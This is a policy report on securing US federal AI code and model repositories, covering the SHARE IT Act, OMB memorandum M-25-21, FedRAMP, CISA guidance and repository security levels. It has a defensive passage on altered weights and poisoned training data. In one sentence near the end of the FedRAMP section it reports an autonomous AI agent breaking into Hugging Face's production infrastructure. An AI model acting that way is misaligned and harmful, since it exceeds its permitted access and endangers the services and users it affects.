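# Security Standards for Government AI Code and Model Repositories, and the Role of CISA

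## AI repositories in government and who secures them

US federal agencies build some of their own artificial intelligence (AI) software and keep it in repositories. A repository is a system that stores files with their version history and controls who can read, change and download them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the most familiar example for code, and Hugging Face is its counterpart for AI models and datasets. An agency can also run a repository on its own server.

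The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), White House memorandum M-25-21, generally requires agencies to share their custom-built AI code and models with one another and, where practicable, to publish the code. This raises the question of whether every repository holding these files should have to meet a baseline, or minimum set of security controls. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian federal networks, is the obvious body to write one. The current rules for government repositories come from several sources and were written mostly for ordinary software.

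### Code, weights and data

The code that trains or runs a model is text and usually small, so a reviewer can read it. The version history records each contributor's changes line by line. A typical accident is a programmer leaving a secret (a password, key or token that grants access to another system) in a file other people can read.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and the matching code can run or alter the model, but nobody can review the weights by reading them. For example, one version of Surya, a model of the Sun's activity from NASA and IBM, is NASA-IBM AI4Science's *solar_wind_surya* on Hugging Face, which consists of a 1.81-gigabyte weights file and a 31-byte readme. If someone replaced the weights, the version history would record that the file had changed, but not how the change affected the forecasts.

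Training data often raises privacy concerns for the people in the records. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, allows patient details in its GitHub repositories only if they are invented for use in tests, according to its *About GitHub Enterprise Cloud*. A VA team that trains a model on real patient records can therefore keep the code there but must store the records elsewhere.

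It is harder to say whether agencies may share a model's weights along with its code. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) warns agencies that a model may reveal sensitive details of its training data, but also tells them not to assume that the model carries the same privacy risk as that data. Someone therefore has to judge each model separately, and the answer can differ even for two models trained on the same records.

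### Three levels of access

In July 2026 CISA published a guide for agencies, *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*. It advises agencies to inventory the software they develop and mark each project for public release, for sharing only within the federal government, or for withholding on legal, security or operational grounds, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). Agencies can use the same three categories for model weights and data. The choice of category also affects which security threats matter most.

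NASA offers the Surya model publicly on Hugging Face and its code on GitHub. It describes the model as a source of early warnings for satellite operators, with images of solar flares predicted two hours ahead. Theft is not a concern because anyone may download the model. An outage at Hugging Face would be an inconvenience, but people who already had a copy could keep using it. The main risk is tampering. A single contributor uploaded the solar wind weights, so an intruder who took over that account could probably replace them with an altered file, and the next satellite operator to download it could not detect the change by looking at the file.

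Suppose NASA had shared Surya only with other agencies, from one government server. Forecasters elsewhere in government would depend on that server, with no public copies to fall back on, so loss of service would become the main concern. They could easily reduce that risk by keeping local copies, but they would then have more places to secure. Tampering would still be a concern, and theft would become one, because an attacker could get in through an account at any partner agency.

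If NASA had instead trained a version on outage records that power companies supplied in confidence, and restricted it to its own staff, theft would be the main danger. The agency could restore a damaged file or restart a server, but it could not recall a stolen copy, and the thief could keep probing the weights for traces of the confidential records.

Agencies move files between these levels. After numerous exposures of encryption keys, passwords and access tokens, the Department of Veterans Affairs set out to make all its public repositories on GitHub.com internal or private. The migration was due to end in March 2026. This makes leaked secrets less harmful, but it is in tension with OMB's aim of making more government code public, although OMB allows an exception where sharing would put an agency's systems at risk.

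### Who is responsible for what

OMB sets management policy for agencies. It wrote the requirement that they share AI code and models, and its Circular A-130 requires a senior official to approve each information system before the agency runs it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical standards that agencies follow to comply. Neither body manages other agencies' servers day to day.

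CISA has a more operational role. It advises civilian agencies, can issue compulsory instructions to them (binding operational directives), and sets deadlines for patching. Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports that the riskiest flaws must now be fixed within days. CISA also releases much of its own software under an "open-by-default" policy, according to its *Open Source Security*, so any baseline it wrote for government repositories ought to apply to its own.

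The National Security Agency (NSA) has the leading role in securing national security systems, which are government systems for intelligence, military or classified work. OMB's memorandum does not cover AI that is part of these systems, and CISA's directives do not apply to them. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center also publishes advice for a wider audience, including *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which it issued with CISA and foreign partners for organizations that run AI from outside developers.

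The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the approval program for commercial cloud services. It has no special authority over a server that an agency builds for itself. Securing that server is the job of the agency's chief information officer, who is responsible for the agency's computer systems and, under federal information security law, for ensuring that they meet security rules.

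OMB has added another official, the Chief AI Officer, who must ensure that the agency inventories, shares and releases its custom AI code and the data used to develop it. An agency may give this job to the official responsible for securing its systems. If different people hold the two jobs, their duties could conflict, and the head of the agency might have to settle a dispute over a particular model.

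### Approval for an agency's own server

Circular A-130 requires an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's decision to let an information system run and to accept the risk that remains after the agency has put its protections in place.

For a repository on an agency's own server, staff first judge how much harm would follow if the information were leaked, altered or unavailable. They rate each of these as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating sets the impact level of the whole system. The agency then takes the ready-made set of controls for that level from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls on matters such as user accounts, logging and backups. It adapts the set to its system and puts the controls in place. Assessors test them, and the authorizing official reads the results and decides whether to approve the system. Monitoring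 continues for as long as the system runs.

A government repository for a public model such as Surya could need the moderate set of controls, because the highest rating applies. Surya's published weights contain nothing secret, so the rating for leaks would be the lowest possible. But if satellite operators act on the model's forecasts, a doctored file could do serious harm, which federal standards rate as a moderate impact.

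These requirements also apply to AI. The Office of Management and Budget told agencies that they must still follow the authorization requirements for AI systems, and that accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate process that does not replace them. However, the catalogue lacks detail about AI files. A control on access to stored information applies to model weights, for example, but agencies must work out for themselves how to protect a weights file well.

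NIST is trying to close that gap with overlays, which adapt the catalogue's controls to a particular kind of system. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems and is now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. Its scope includes training data, test data and model weights.

### Approval for a commercial host

An agency that puts its files on GitHub cannot inspect and configure the whole service itself. GSA addresses this through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews cloud services against common requirements so that many agencies can reuse the results.

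An agency that uses a FedRAMP-approved product must still set the impact level of its own system and accept the risk itself. People inside and outside government have often taken the approval to mean that any agency may simply start using the product, a reading that FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* rejects. The program now calls its approval a "certification" and sorts services into Classes A to D instead of low, moderate and high, so that nobody confuses the certification with an agency's own authorization to operate. For services that an agency sponsors under the program's older rules, the final text of June 2026 makes certification depend on an agency authorization that is already complete (FedRAMP, 2026).

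In October 2018, GitHub (2018) announced that its Business Cloud product had met FedRAMP's Tailored controls, which suit low-impact data and source code. A FedRAMP marketplace record, very probably GitHub's because the dates match, still lists the service as low-impact, with 21 agency authorizations. The VA authorized a different GitHub product, with storage in the United States, at its own moderate level. That authorization covers sensitive but unclassified development work and excludes health records. Whether GitHub is approved therefore depends on the product, the agency and the kind of file.

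Agencies also have limited authority to require more of a commercial host. Draft FedRAMP rules from May 2026 forbid agencies to place extra security requirements on a certified service unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need (FedRAMP, 2026). The draft was still labeled "Needs Review", but FedRAMP presents it as a summary of what existing law and OMB policy require. A chief information officer who wanted a host to go beyond FedRAMP's requirements and check weights files for tampering would first have to make the case for that need. A common baseline for AI files on commercial hosts would therefore work best as part of FedRAMP's requirements, which GSA, not CISA, writes.

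Hugging Face hosts NASA's weights, but it is unclear whether the company holds any FedRAMP certification. It may not need one for this purpose. The draft rules require agencies to authorize a cloud service before using it "inside a federal information system", and NASA could argue that a public download page for finished weights is outside its systems. That argument is weaker if another agency's forecasting software downloads the file from that page automatically, because the page is then part of how a government system works. The security risk is real. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's production infrastructure in July 2026, although Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

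### What CISA has written so far

As of early December 2026, CISA has no known standard, binding or voluntary, written specifically for government AI repositories. It has published a good deal of related advice. In September 2025, CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed seven publications, all guidance or commentary, on topics such as securing training data and testing AI systems.

The closest match in subject is a 2024 blog post, *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, by Cable and Black, who wrote as CISA officials. They said that platforms distributing AI source code, models, weights or training data "should work towards" a set of security principles that CISA helped produce for software package repositories. But the principles are voluntary, and Cable and Black addressed platform operators in general and left them to consider what might be different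 for AI.

CISA wrote the July 2026 guide for the right audience, federal agencies, but the guide is not binding. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* quotes an official saying that CISA "encourages" civilian agencies to put the practices into effect. The guide's advice on AI, as CyberScoop and Help Net Security describe it, is about whether an agency should trust a model released by someone else, while its advice on publishing is about software. Neither covers how an agency should guard the weights of a model it has trained itself.

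CISA's role in the government's wider AI work is also somewhat uncertain. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the new task force did not include CISA. Experts warned that without the agency, the task force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators.

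## The duty to share: the SHARE IT Act and OMB memorandum M-25-21

In August 2016 OMB issued the Federal Source Code Policy, memorandum M-16-21, which required agencies to keep an inventory of their custom code and make new code available to one another. According to Digital.gov's *Requirements for achieving efficiency, transparency, and innovation*, a pilot program also required them to release at least 20% of new custom code each year as open source software, which anyone may read, use and change. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2024) reported that thirteen agencies still did not share their code after seven years. It said this was partly because nobody had to report the agencies that refused.

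Congress then wrote the duty into law with the *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), or SHARE IT Act, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2024. OMB issued its AI memorandum, M-25-21, in April 2025. The Act covers all custom software and the memorandum covers only AI, so an agency's AI code will often fall under both. Neither sets security requirements for the repository that holds the code.

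### What the Act covers

The Act defines custom-developed code as source code that a contractor produces under a federal contract, that the federal government alone pays for, or that a federal employee writes as part of the job. The definition excludes commercial software and throwaway code, such as a script written to try out a new library. The exclusion for throwaway code could matter for AI, because much of the work on a model consists of experiments, but it does not exempt everything a data scientist writes. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tells its staff in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that the Act covers data analysis code.

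It is less clear whether the Act covers model weights. The Act defines source code as "computer commands written in a computer programming language", and weights are numbers, not commands. But agencies must also store the "artifacts required to develop, build, test, and deploy the code". A program that uses a trained model to sort insurance claims cannot sort them without the model's weights, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the weights are such an artifact. The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) did not contain the phrase about artifacts, which Congress added before passage. The Act also mentions "data models", but this term normally means a description of how a database is organized.

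Each agency must own its custom code, keep it in at least one repository and set up a procedure for federal employees to access it. The repository can be public or private, and the Act only requires agencies to publish metadata describing the code. The metadata must show whether the code was developed under a contract and include any contract number and a link to the repository, even if the repository is private. An attacker can therefore learn where an agency keeps its code and probably which company wrote it, although the link alone does not give access.

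The Act also changes what agencies must obtain from contractors. The government already had broad rights to use most custom software that it paid for, but those rights did not include delivery of the source code unless the contract required it, according to Morrison & Foerster's *SHARE IT Act Requires Agencies to Share Custom-Developed Source Code*. An agency could therefore have the right to share a program without having its source code. Agencies must now acquire and use rights that let the whole government access and modify the code. The rule applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid on or after June 21, 2025.

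The Act exempts classified code, code written mainly for national security systems, and code from intelligence agencies. It also exempts code that an agency could withhold from a public records request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). An agency's chief information officer can exempt more code if another law forbids sharing it, as export controls might, or if sharing it would create an identifiable risk to someone's privacy.

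There is no separate exemption for code that would help an attacker. Keeping such code in a private repository is usually enough to protect it. But if an agency did not want even other agencies' staff to see how its fraud detection program works, its chief information officer would have to find a FOIA exemption that fits and justify it in a yearly report.

### Deadlines, and a framework that did not become law

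The Act counts most of its deadlines from the day it was signed. The federal chief information officer, who heads OMB's Office of Electronic Government, is responsible for the reporting rules and the annual report.

| Due | Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 22, 2025 | Federal chief information officer sets reporting rules for agencies | Unclear |
| June 21, 2025 | Each agency adopts a code-sharing policy | At least one policy is dated later |
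| July 21, 2025 | Agencies store their code and publish metadata | Conflicting evidence |
| December 23, 2025 | First annual report; revised federal purchasing rules | Unclear |
| December 23, 2026 | Government Accountability Office assesses the results | Not yet due |
| No date | OMB issues guidance on best practices | Probably issued, but not as a memorandum under the Act's name |

Sources seem to conflict on whether agencies met the July 2025 deadline. GovCIO Media's *New SHARE IT Act Mandates Federal Code Sharing to Cut Software Costs* reports that HHS and two of its agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), met it. But GSA's compliance table, *Federal Agency Source Code Repositories*, lists all of its roughly 60 entries as "Not yet reported", including those for HHS and OMB.

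Both could be true, because the table records whether an agency has given its repository's address to Data.gov, the government's data catalog, and an agency could publish its metadata without doing that. The table is also undated and includes the Federal Election Commission, which the Act's definition of an agency excludes, so it is not a careful audit. If it is current, though, Data.gov cannot yet provide a list of the repositories that a security baseline would have to cover.

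The SHARE IT Act, as enacted, does not require the federal chief information officer to establish a framework for reviewing government software. Federal News Network's *Agencies required to share custom software under new law* and GovCIO Media both reported such a requirement, with a deadline of December 2025. It comes from the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, an earlier version of the bill. The House bill, which Congress passed, never included the framework.

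The Senate's framework would have included guidance on how often repositories should undergo security audits and which official would be responsible, but nothing in the final Act replaces that guidance.

The Act does require OMB to issue guidance on best practices, but it sets no deadline. OMB seems to have issued some, since *Treasury Directive 81-12* (2026), the Treasury Department's code-sharing policy, cites OMB guidance under the relevant provision as one of its authorities. But the White House list of OMB memoranda, with entries up to June 24, 2026, has none titled for the Act. OMB may have sent the guidance to agencies in some other form. Without the text, it is impossible to tell whether the guidance deals with security.

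### What M-25-21 adds for AI

Section 2(b) of the memorandum goes further than the Act by naming models and weights as part of the custom code that agencies must "proactively share" with the rest of the government. The requirement applies whether agency staff or a contractor did the work, but it covers only AI applications in active use, which excludes models that are still in development or retired.

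Second, agencies must release and maintain AI code as open source software in a public repository "where practicable", a phrase OMB did not define. It is also unclear whether "AI code" includes model weights here. The sentence on sharing within government treats weights as part of the code, which suggests that agencies must publish them too. But a later sentence lists "AI code, models, and data" separately. The narrower reading, which excludes weights, seems more natural because OMB named weights when it wanted agencies to share them. If that reading is correct, the memorandum did not require NASA to publish Surya's weights.

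Four exceptions apply to both duties:

- A law or regulation restricts sharing. Examples are patent law, export controls and the rules on classified information.
- Sharing would create an identifiable risk to national security, to the confidentiality of government information, to someone's privacy, or to the public's rights or safety.
- A contract prevents the agency from sharing.
- Sharing would create an identifiable risk to the agency's mission, programs or operations, or to the stability, security or integrity of its systems or personnel.

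The last exception covers the security concern that the Act leaves out. It is broad because the risk must be identifiable but need not meet any threshold for likelihood or severity. Section 2(b) also does not specify which official approves an exception or require agencies to report the exceptions they use.

However, a memorandum cannot override a statute. The agency with the fraud detection program could cite the last exception and decline to publish its code. Unless one of the Act's own exemptions applied, it would still have to publish the metadata and store the code where federal employees can request access. The contract exception should matter less over time, because the Act now requires agencies to obtain sharing rights in new contracts.

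The rule for training and test data is weaker. Agencies must list such data in their data inventories if the OPEN Government Data Act of 2019 and OMB's guidance require it, but listing data does not mean releasing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026), OMB's guidance covers only data that is structured and logically grouped. A table of insurance claims or an organized database of images would qualify, but a loose collection of documents gathered to train a chatbot might not. Data.gov publishes a description of the listed data and usually a link, while the data itself stays with the agency. Several requirements for these inventories were due at the end of September 2026, according to FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026).

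OMB warns that a model may reveal its training data and says agencies "should assess" this risk, but does not require them to. Section 2(b) contains no test for assessing it.

The memorandum still appears to be in force. In June 2026, the White House list of memoranda had no later title that looked like a replacement, and GSA (2026) had aligned its own AI directive with the memorandum that March. The list also still included the memorandum, but this is weak evidence because the list keeps memoranda that OMB has withdrawn.

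### Who falls outside

Both the Act and the memorandum exclude national security systems, but the Act also exempts all code that intelligence agencies develop. The memorandum excludes AI only when it is a component of a national security system, so a tool that an intelligence agency uses to sort job applications could still come under its sharing rules.

The Act has no research exemption, but the memorandum does not govern AI that agencies use to carry out basic or applied research, unless the purpose is to develop AI applications for agency use. If a government astronomer trains a model to classify galaxies, the Act probably requires the code to be in a repository, while the weights might fall outside both texts.

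The Act and the memorandum both use a legal definition of "agency" that excludes government-owned facilities run by contractors, including national defense research laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The Act may still cover some code from these laboratories, because it also applies to code that a contractor produces under a contract with an agency, and the companies that run the laboratories work under such contracts. But that would apply only to contracts put out to bid since June 2025, and many laboratory contracts are older.

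### What the texts require of the host

The Act contains almost nothing about how to secure a repository. It requires private repositories to limit access to authorized users, but does not specify how the host should check who they are. Repositories should also contain revision history "as appropriate", which would help investigators trace a change after an attack. The Act has no requirements for encryption, access logs, backups, scanning for secrets or proof that a file is genuine.

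Section 2(b) of M-25-21 adds no security requirements for repositories. The memorandum gave agencies 270 days, until late December 2025, to update their internal policies on matters such as open source software and cybersecurity, and left most of the details to them. The authorization process under Circular A-130 still covers the repositories because it applies to agency systems, but there are no security rules specific to repositories.

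The best way to set a security baseline is through OMB's guidance under the Act. Each agency's policy must ensure that its code follows OMB's best practices "for operating repositories and version control systems". Congress described the purpose of these systems as tracking changes and helping developers collaborate, but OMB could presumably include security practices, which agencies would then have to follow. The Act assigns this guidance to OMB and does not mention CISA, so CISA could draft the security practices but would need OMB to adopt them.

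For now, agencies write their own rules. The Treasury Department requires its bureaus to keep non-sensitive code in a commercial cloud repository, and the code must not contain embedded passwords or sensitive operational data. The department's chief information officer (CIO) decides which platforms are acceptable, and each bureau's CIO certifies compliance. Treasury may also consider leaving code out when the designated repository cannot meet the required security controls, although the Act does not list this as a ground for doing so.

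Other agencies emphasize openness more. The Department of the Interior promotes sharing "to the greatest extent permitted by law", and GSA (2026) committed to an "open-first approach" in an open source policy it signed in January. Two agencies could therefore hold copies of the same model under quite different rules.

### The Medicare agency's practice

CMS, which runs the Medicare and Medicaid health insurance programs, has gone further than most agencies. It built its system around code.json, a small text file that a team adds to its repository to record the project's name, description, license, address and hours of work.

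A CMS team that writes a program to find errors in insurance claims, for example, can create a metadata file describing it by filling in a web form. The team can also install a GitHub tool that creates the file, detects the programming languages, estimates the labor hours and keeps the file up to date. Another program then scans the agency's repositories and combines the files into one index. CMS offers all of these tools to other agencies through its guide, *Enabling Reuse of Federal Source Code*, and HHS has adopted the same approach in its own guide of the same name.

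A developer at another agency could find the claims program in the index and reuse it. But the developer couldn't tell from the fields HHS describes whether the downloaded copy is the one CMS built. Checking that would require a provenance record, a verifiable account of where the file came from and what anyone has done to it.

HHS's guidance also shows how easily agencies can disagree about what the law covers. HHS tells staff that the Act applies to code created on or after July 21, 2025, and that the 2016 policy covers older code back to August 2016. But the Act's start date is a month before the July date HHS gives, and the Act also applies to older code that a federal employee revises. It would therefore cover a 2020 training script that a CMS employee edits today, although HHS's summary excludes it.

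CMS handles security with checklists, which its open source office based on advice from CISA, NIST and HHS and on two industry tools, according to GovCIO Media's *Fed Efficiency Drive Includes Code-Sharing Law, Metahumans*. The tools are OpenSSF Scorecard, which automatically rates a project's security practices, and GitLeaks, which searches code and its history for secrets. CMS made the checklists official policy by referring to them in its technical reference architecture, the document that sets out how its systems should work. CISA's voluntary advice has thus become part of an agency's official policy.

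GovCIO Media calls the checklists "inbound", which suggests that they mainly cover code that CMS takes in rather than code it releases. Both tools are useful for ordinary software, but neither could detect that someone had altered a model's weights to change its behavior.

### The case for sharing and the security objection

The main argument for sharing code is that it saves money. The Office of Congressman Nick Langworthy's *Langworthy, Cruz Legislation to End Wasteful Federal Spending on Redundant Software* puts government spending on software development at about $6 billion a year. Agencies sometimes pay contractors to write code that another agency already has. Remy DeCausemaker, who leads open source work at CMS, estimated that reusing 1% of the agency's code would save $5 million and reusing half would save about $250 million. Both estimates seem to assume that reuse saves the full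 cost of writing the code, without subtracting the cost of adapting and checking it.

The measured savings are smaller. Federal News Network reported a GSA estimate that one shareable website tool saved agencies $100,000 per project. The savings could be greater for AI, since an agency that receives trained weights doesn't have to pay to train the model.

Sharing also lets more people look for mistakes. In its 2016 policy, the White House quoted a Defense Department memorandum which argued that broad review of public code can find defects that a small team would miss. The Senate version of the bill similarly stated that agencies could audit shared code together. There is also a democratic argument for sharing. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee noted that if a contractor keeps sole control of a computer model that an agency uses to analyze regulations, the public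 cannot obtain the code under FOIA.

The security objection to sharing code is that attackers can search it for flaws and forgotten passwords, and if many agencies reuse one program, a single flaw affects all of them. The VA took this risk seriously enough to close its public repositories. But the risk of leaking a password justifies checking code before release rather than keeping all of it private. CISA's advice to sort projects into public, government-only and withheld seems better than a single rule.

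The objection is stronger for weights, since nobody can check them by reading and every agency that receives a copy has to protect it. That protection would cost money, but the Act authorizes no additional funds. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Senate version to cost only about $2 million through 2029, mostly for writing policies and reports, because the 2016 policy already required most of the sharing.

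## CISA's voluntary advice for repositories: the 2024 maturity levels and the 2026 open source guide

The SHARE IT Act and M-25-21 contain almost no security requirements for repositories, so an agency that wants more detail must rely on voluntary advice. In February 2024, CISA and an industry group released security levels for services that distribute software, and in July 2026, CISA issued its open source guide for federal agencies. Both are optional, although CISA can make some of its instructions to agencies compulsory.

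### Security levels for package repositories

A package is a bundle of software that a computer can install automatically, and a package repository stores packages and delivers them on request. PyPI does this for Python, the main programming language for AI, and npm does it for JavaScript. A developer types a package's name into a command-line tool, which downloads the package and its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. An attacker who tampers with one popular package can therefore get into many systems.

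*Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) defines four levels of security for package repositories. Jack Cable worked at CISA and Zach Steindler at GitHub, and they wrote it with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. Level 0 means very little security. Level 1 is basic security, which every repository should at least be working toward. Level 2 is moderate, and Level 3 is advanced. Cable and Steindler call Level 3 "more aspirational", especially for smaller repositories.

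A repository has a separate level on each of four tracks: authentication (checking who a user is), authorization (controlling what a user or an automated program may do), general capabilities, and command-line tools. Some tracks do not apply to every repository. For example, the services that distribute Go language packages have no user accounts, so they need no account recovery policy.

CISA (2024) described the levels as voluntary when it announced them. According to Cable and Steindler's announcement, *OpenSSF Securing Software Repositories Working Group Releases Principles for Package Repository Security* (2024), operators score themselves and use the result to plan improvements or apply for funding. Cable and Steindler kept repositories' limited resources in mind, since nonprofit organizations run many of them.

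### What each track protects against

The authentication track aims to prevent account theft. At Level 1, a repository verifies users' email addresses, publishes its account recovery rules and blocks repeated password guesses. It also offers multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app. Offering MFA only by text message doesn't meet this level. If someone changes a password or turns off MFA, the repository emails the package's maintainers, the people who publish and update it.

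An attacker can still get around a code from an app with a fake login page that passes whatever the victim types to the real site. At Level 2 the repository therefore supports methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key, which will not work on a site with the wrong address. MFA becomes compulsory for critical packages, for example the 1% with the most downloads. The repository also checks for expired domains in maintainers' email addresses, because an attacker could buy one, request a password reset and receive the email. At Level 3 every maintainer must use MFA, and those with critical packages must use a kind that resists phishing.

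The authorization track deals mainly with automated publishing. Many teams publish packages with a script that logs in with an API key, a long password for programs. At Level 1, a team can restrict each key to particular packages, which limits the damage if the key leaks. Keys also start with a recognizable prefix so scanning tools can find them in public files. Level 2 separates the right to publish from the right to manage users, so an intruder who takes over a publisher's account cannot also add users or remove the real owners.

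At Level 3 the repository issues keys that expire quickly. In an arrangement known as Trusted Publishers, the service that builds the package proves its identity to the repository and receives a temporary key, so the team no longer has to store a permanent one. Larson, who announced OpenSSF's guide to the method, wrote that it avoids many security and operational problems with long-lived secrets. PyPI (2025) reported that the share of files uploaded through Trusted Publishers rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025.

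A Level 3 repository must also support build provenance, a record that links a package to the exact version of its source code and the instructions used to build it. If an attacker slips malicious code into the finished package, investigators can use the record to find where it entered. Steindler says in *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* that such records helped people respond when attackers compromised Ultralytics, an image recognition package on PyPI, in December 2024.

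The general track covers the repository as a whole. A repository at Level 1 has a policy that lets security researchers report flaws without fear of legal action, and it tries to fix those flaws within 90 days. It also takes steps against typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name similar to a popular package's to catch people who mistype the real one. One remedy is to put the owner's name in front of every package name.

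Level 2 bars anyone from replacing a published version, or from deleting it and reusing its name and number. Otherwise, an attacker could swap in a malicious file after users had checked the original. Level 2 repositories also scan for known malware and let users report suspicious packages. Level 3 adds a public event log, where outsiders can spot unusual activity, and regular security reviews of the repository's own infrastructure. Established repositories are still adding these features. Packagist, the PHP repository, covered fixed versions and a public log in a May 2026 security update, according to *this week in package management* (2026).

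The last track concerns the tool on the user's computer. At Level 1 a user can ask for a particular version or hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If anyone has altered the file, its hash will almost certainly be different and the tool will reject it. At Level 2 the tool warns about known flaws in dependencies. At Level 3 it can replace flawed dependencies with newer versions where possible and produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. If a component turns out to have a flaw, an agency can search its SBOMs to see which systems contain that component.

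### An early version that nobody has replaced

The published text is still version 0.1 from February 2024, and there is no sign of a newer version. On the day of the release, steiza (2024), very probably Steindler's GitHub account, opened a discussion to collect ideas for version 0.2, and was still suggesting additions in September 2025. OpenSSF brought package repositories together for a security forum in February 2026, but its summary, *Advancing Package Repository Security Through Collaboration* (2026), does not mention a new version. The group has instead added some of the details in separate guides on topics such as deletion policies and build provenance, which OpenSSF lists alongside the levels.

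At a CISA summit on open source software, a small group of people who use package repositories discussed the levels. *Brainstorm ideas on how to improve "Principles for Package Repository Security"*, the notes Wheeler posted afterwards, records that the group found the requirements too specific. They wanted the document to state each goal first and then give the features as examples of how to reach it. An agency could apply a goal such as "users can detect a replaced file" to AI model weights more easily than a rule about software packages.

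The group's other main complaint was about money. Many repositories would like to comply but lack the staff, and the notes give ten as a common number of people supporting a major infrastructure service. Funding may be improving. In September 2026, OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) announced that large technology companies were committing to sustainable funding for public repositories. An agency would still need to fund its own repository from its budget.

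### Extending the levels to AI

In a 2024 blog post for CISA, Cable and Black urged AI platforms to work toward these levels. They noted that CISA had already highlighted steps taken by five large package repositories, including PyPI and npm, and argued that AI developers should learn from this experience instead of starting again.

The post followed CISA's response to a Commerce Department agency's request for comment on models with widely available weights. Much of that debate was about people who use models to do deliberate harm, such as cyberattacks. Cable and Black wanted equal attention for harm that the organization running the model does not intend, such as harm from a security flaw in a model that a power company uses. Repository security deals with this second kind of harm, and can help the power company get the genuine file. It does not prevent criminals from downloading that file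 and misusing it.

The post does not adapt the levels to AI, so an agency that runs its own platform has to adapt them itself.

### Scoring a hypothetical agency hub

Suppose NASA set up a hub on a government server where a dozen agencies share models, including a government-only version of Surya. In the table below, the hub reaches a level only if it meets all the requirements for that level and the levels below it. The table lists the features that decide the score and assumes the hub handles routine matters, such as account recovery, properly.

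| Track | What the hub does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | All users log in with government smart cards | 3 |
| Authorization | Each team has a permanent upload key that works only for its own models, and anyone who can upload can also add users | 1 |
| General capabilities | Model names begin with the agency's name and researchers can report flaws, but teams can overwrite old files | 1 |
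| Command-line tools | A download script always fetches the newest file | 0 |

The hub does well on authentication because federal employees already have smart cards, which resist phishing and replace passwords. But an attacker who finds an upload key in a shared script can replace a model without logging in with a smart card, so the hub's weakest track matters more than its average.

The hub's general score is also uneven. Government systems undergo security assessments as part of their authorization to operate, so the hub probably meets the Level 3 requirement for regular reviews, but it stays at Level 1 because teams can overwrite files. A forecaster could test Surya in March and then download a different file in April with the same name and version number.

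NASA could fix this with little work by making every published version permanent and adding support for hash checks to the download script. The script would then reach Level 1. To reach Level 2 on the general track, the hub would also need malware scanning, a way to report suspicious models and warnings about flawed dependencies. Replacing the permanent upload keys would take more work, because every team would have to change how it publishes.

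### What the levels miss

Suppose the hub has reached Level 3 on every track, and an intruder takes control of a NASA scientist's computer while the scientist is logged in. The intruder uploads a new version of Surya with weights slightly altered so that it underestimates large solar flares.

The login is genuine and the scientist has permission to publish. The rule against replacing old versions does not prevent the release of a new one. A malware scanner would find nothing, because it looks for known malicious code and files and the intruder has only changed some numbers. The event log would record an ordinary release by an ordinary user. Forecasters who had tied their systems to the old version's hash would be safe until they updated.

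Build provenance would help most, since the altered file would lack a record from NASA's usual training process. However, a Level 3 repository only has to support such records, and its users can publish without them. To block the file, the hub would have to reject any model without a record. Even then, the record would only link the weights to a version of the code and a set of instructions. If someone had poisoned the training data so that the model learned the wrong behavior, the model would be unsafe even if the record were accurate.

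Software is also easier to check than model weights, because anyone with the source code can often rebuild a package and compare the result with the published one. Repeating the training of a large model can be extremely expensive, and the new weights will often differ slightly from the old ones even without tampering. A digital signature would show who released the weights, but not how the model behaves. The hub would need to test each new version, for example by running it on past solar flares and comparing its forecasts with those of the previous version. None of the four tracks includes such a test, and a careful attacker might still design a change that passes it.

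Very large files cause practical problems. To check a hash, a computer has to read the whole file. On a disk that reads 500 megabytes a second, this takes about four seconds for Surya's 1.81 gigabytes but more than 20 minutes for a 700-gigabyte language model. Keeping every version of a model's weights also takes far more storage than keeping every version of its code. Twenty versions of that language model would fill 14 terabytes.

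Developers usually split large models into many files, so it is useful to check each one separately. In the discussion that steiza opened, the commenter gmollett noticed that the levels lacked a proper scale for checking that files are intact. gmollett proposed one that ended with checks on individual files, both at installation and later without an internet connection. An agency could then find a damaged or altered file and download only that file again.

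The levels also lack any control over who may download a file. The separate roles at Level 2 are for managing users and publishing packages, which suits a public service whose files are meant to be downloaded. This works less well for a government-only hub, which could reach Level 3 on every track while letting every employee of every agency copy a model trained on confidential records.

The levels also omit some basic security measures, some deliberately. Draft rules for additions to the levels exclude measures that are already widespread, such as encrypted web connections, because the document is meant to help repositories plan improvements. One reviewer objected that operators should not take encryption for granted, especially on new servers. The group at CISA's summit said that none of the features would matter if the repository's own infrastructure was insecure. The July 2026 break-in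 at Hugging Face was a breach of such infrastructure.

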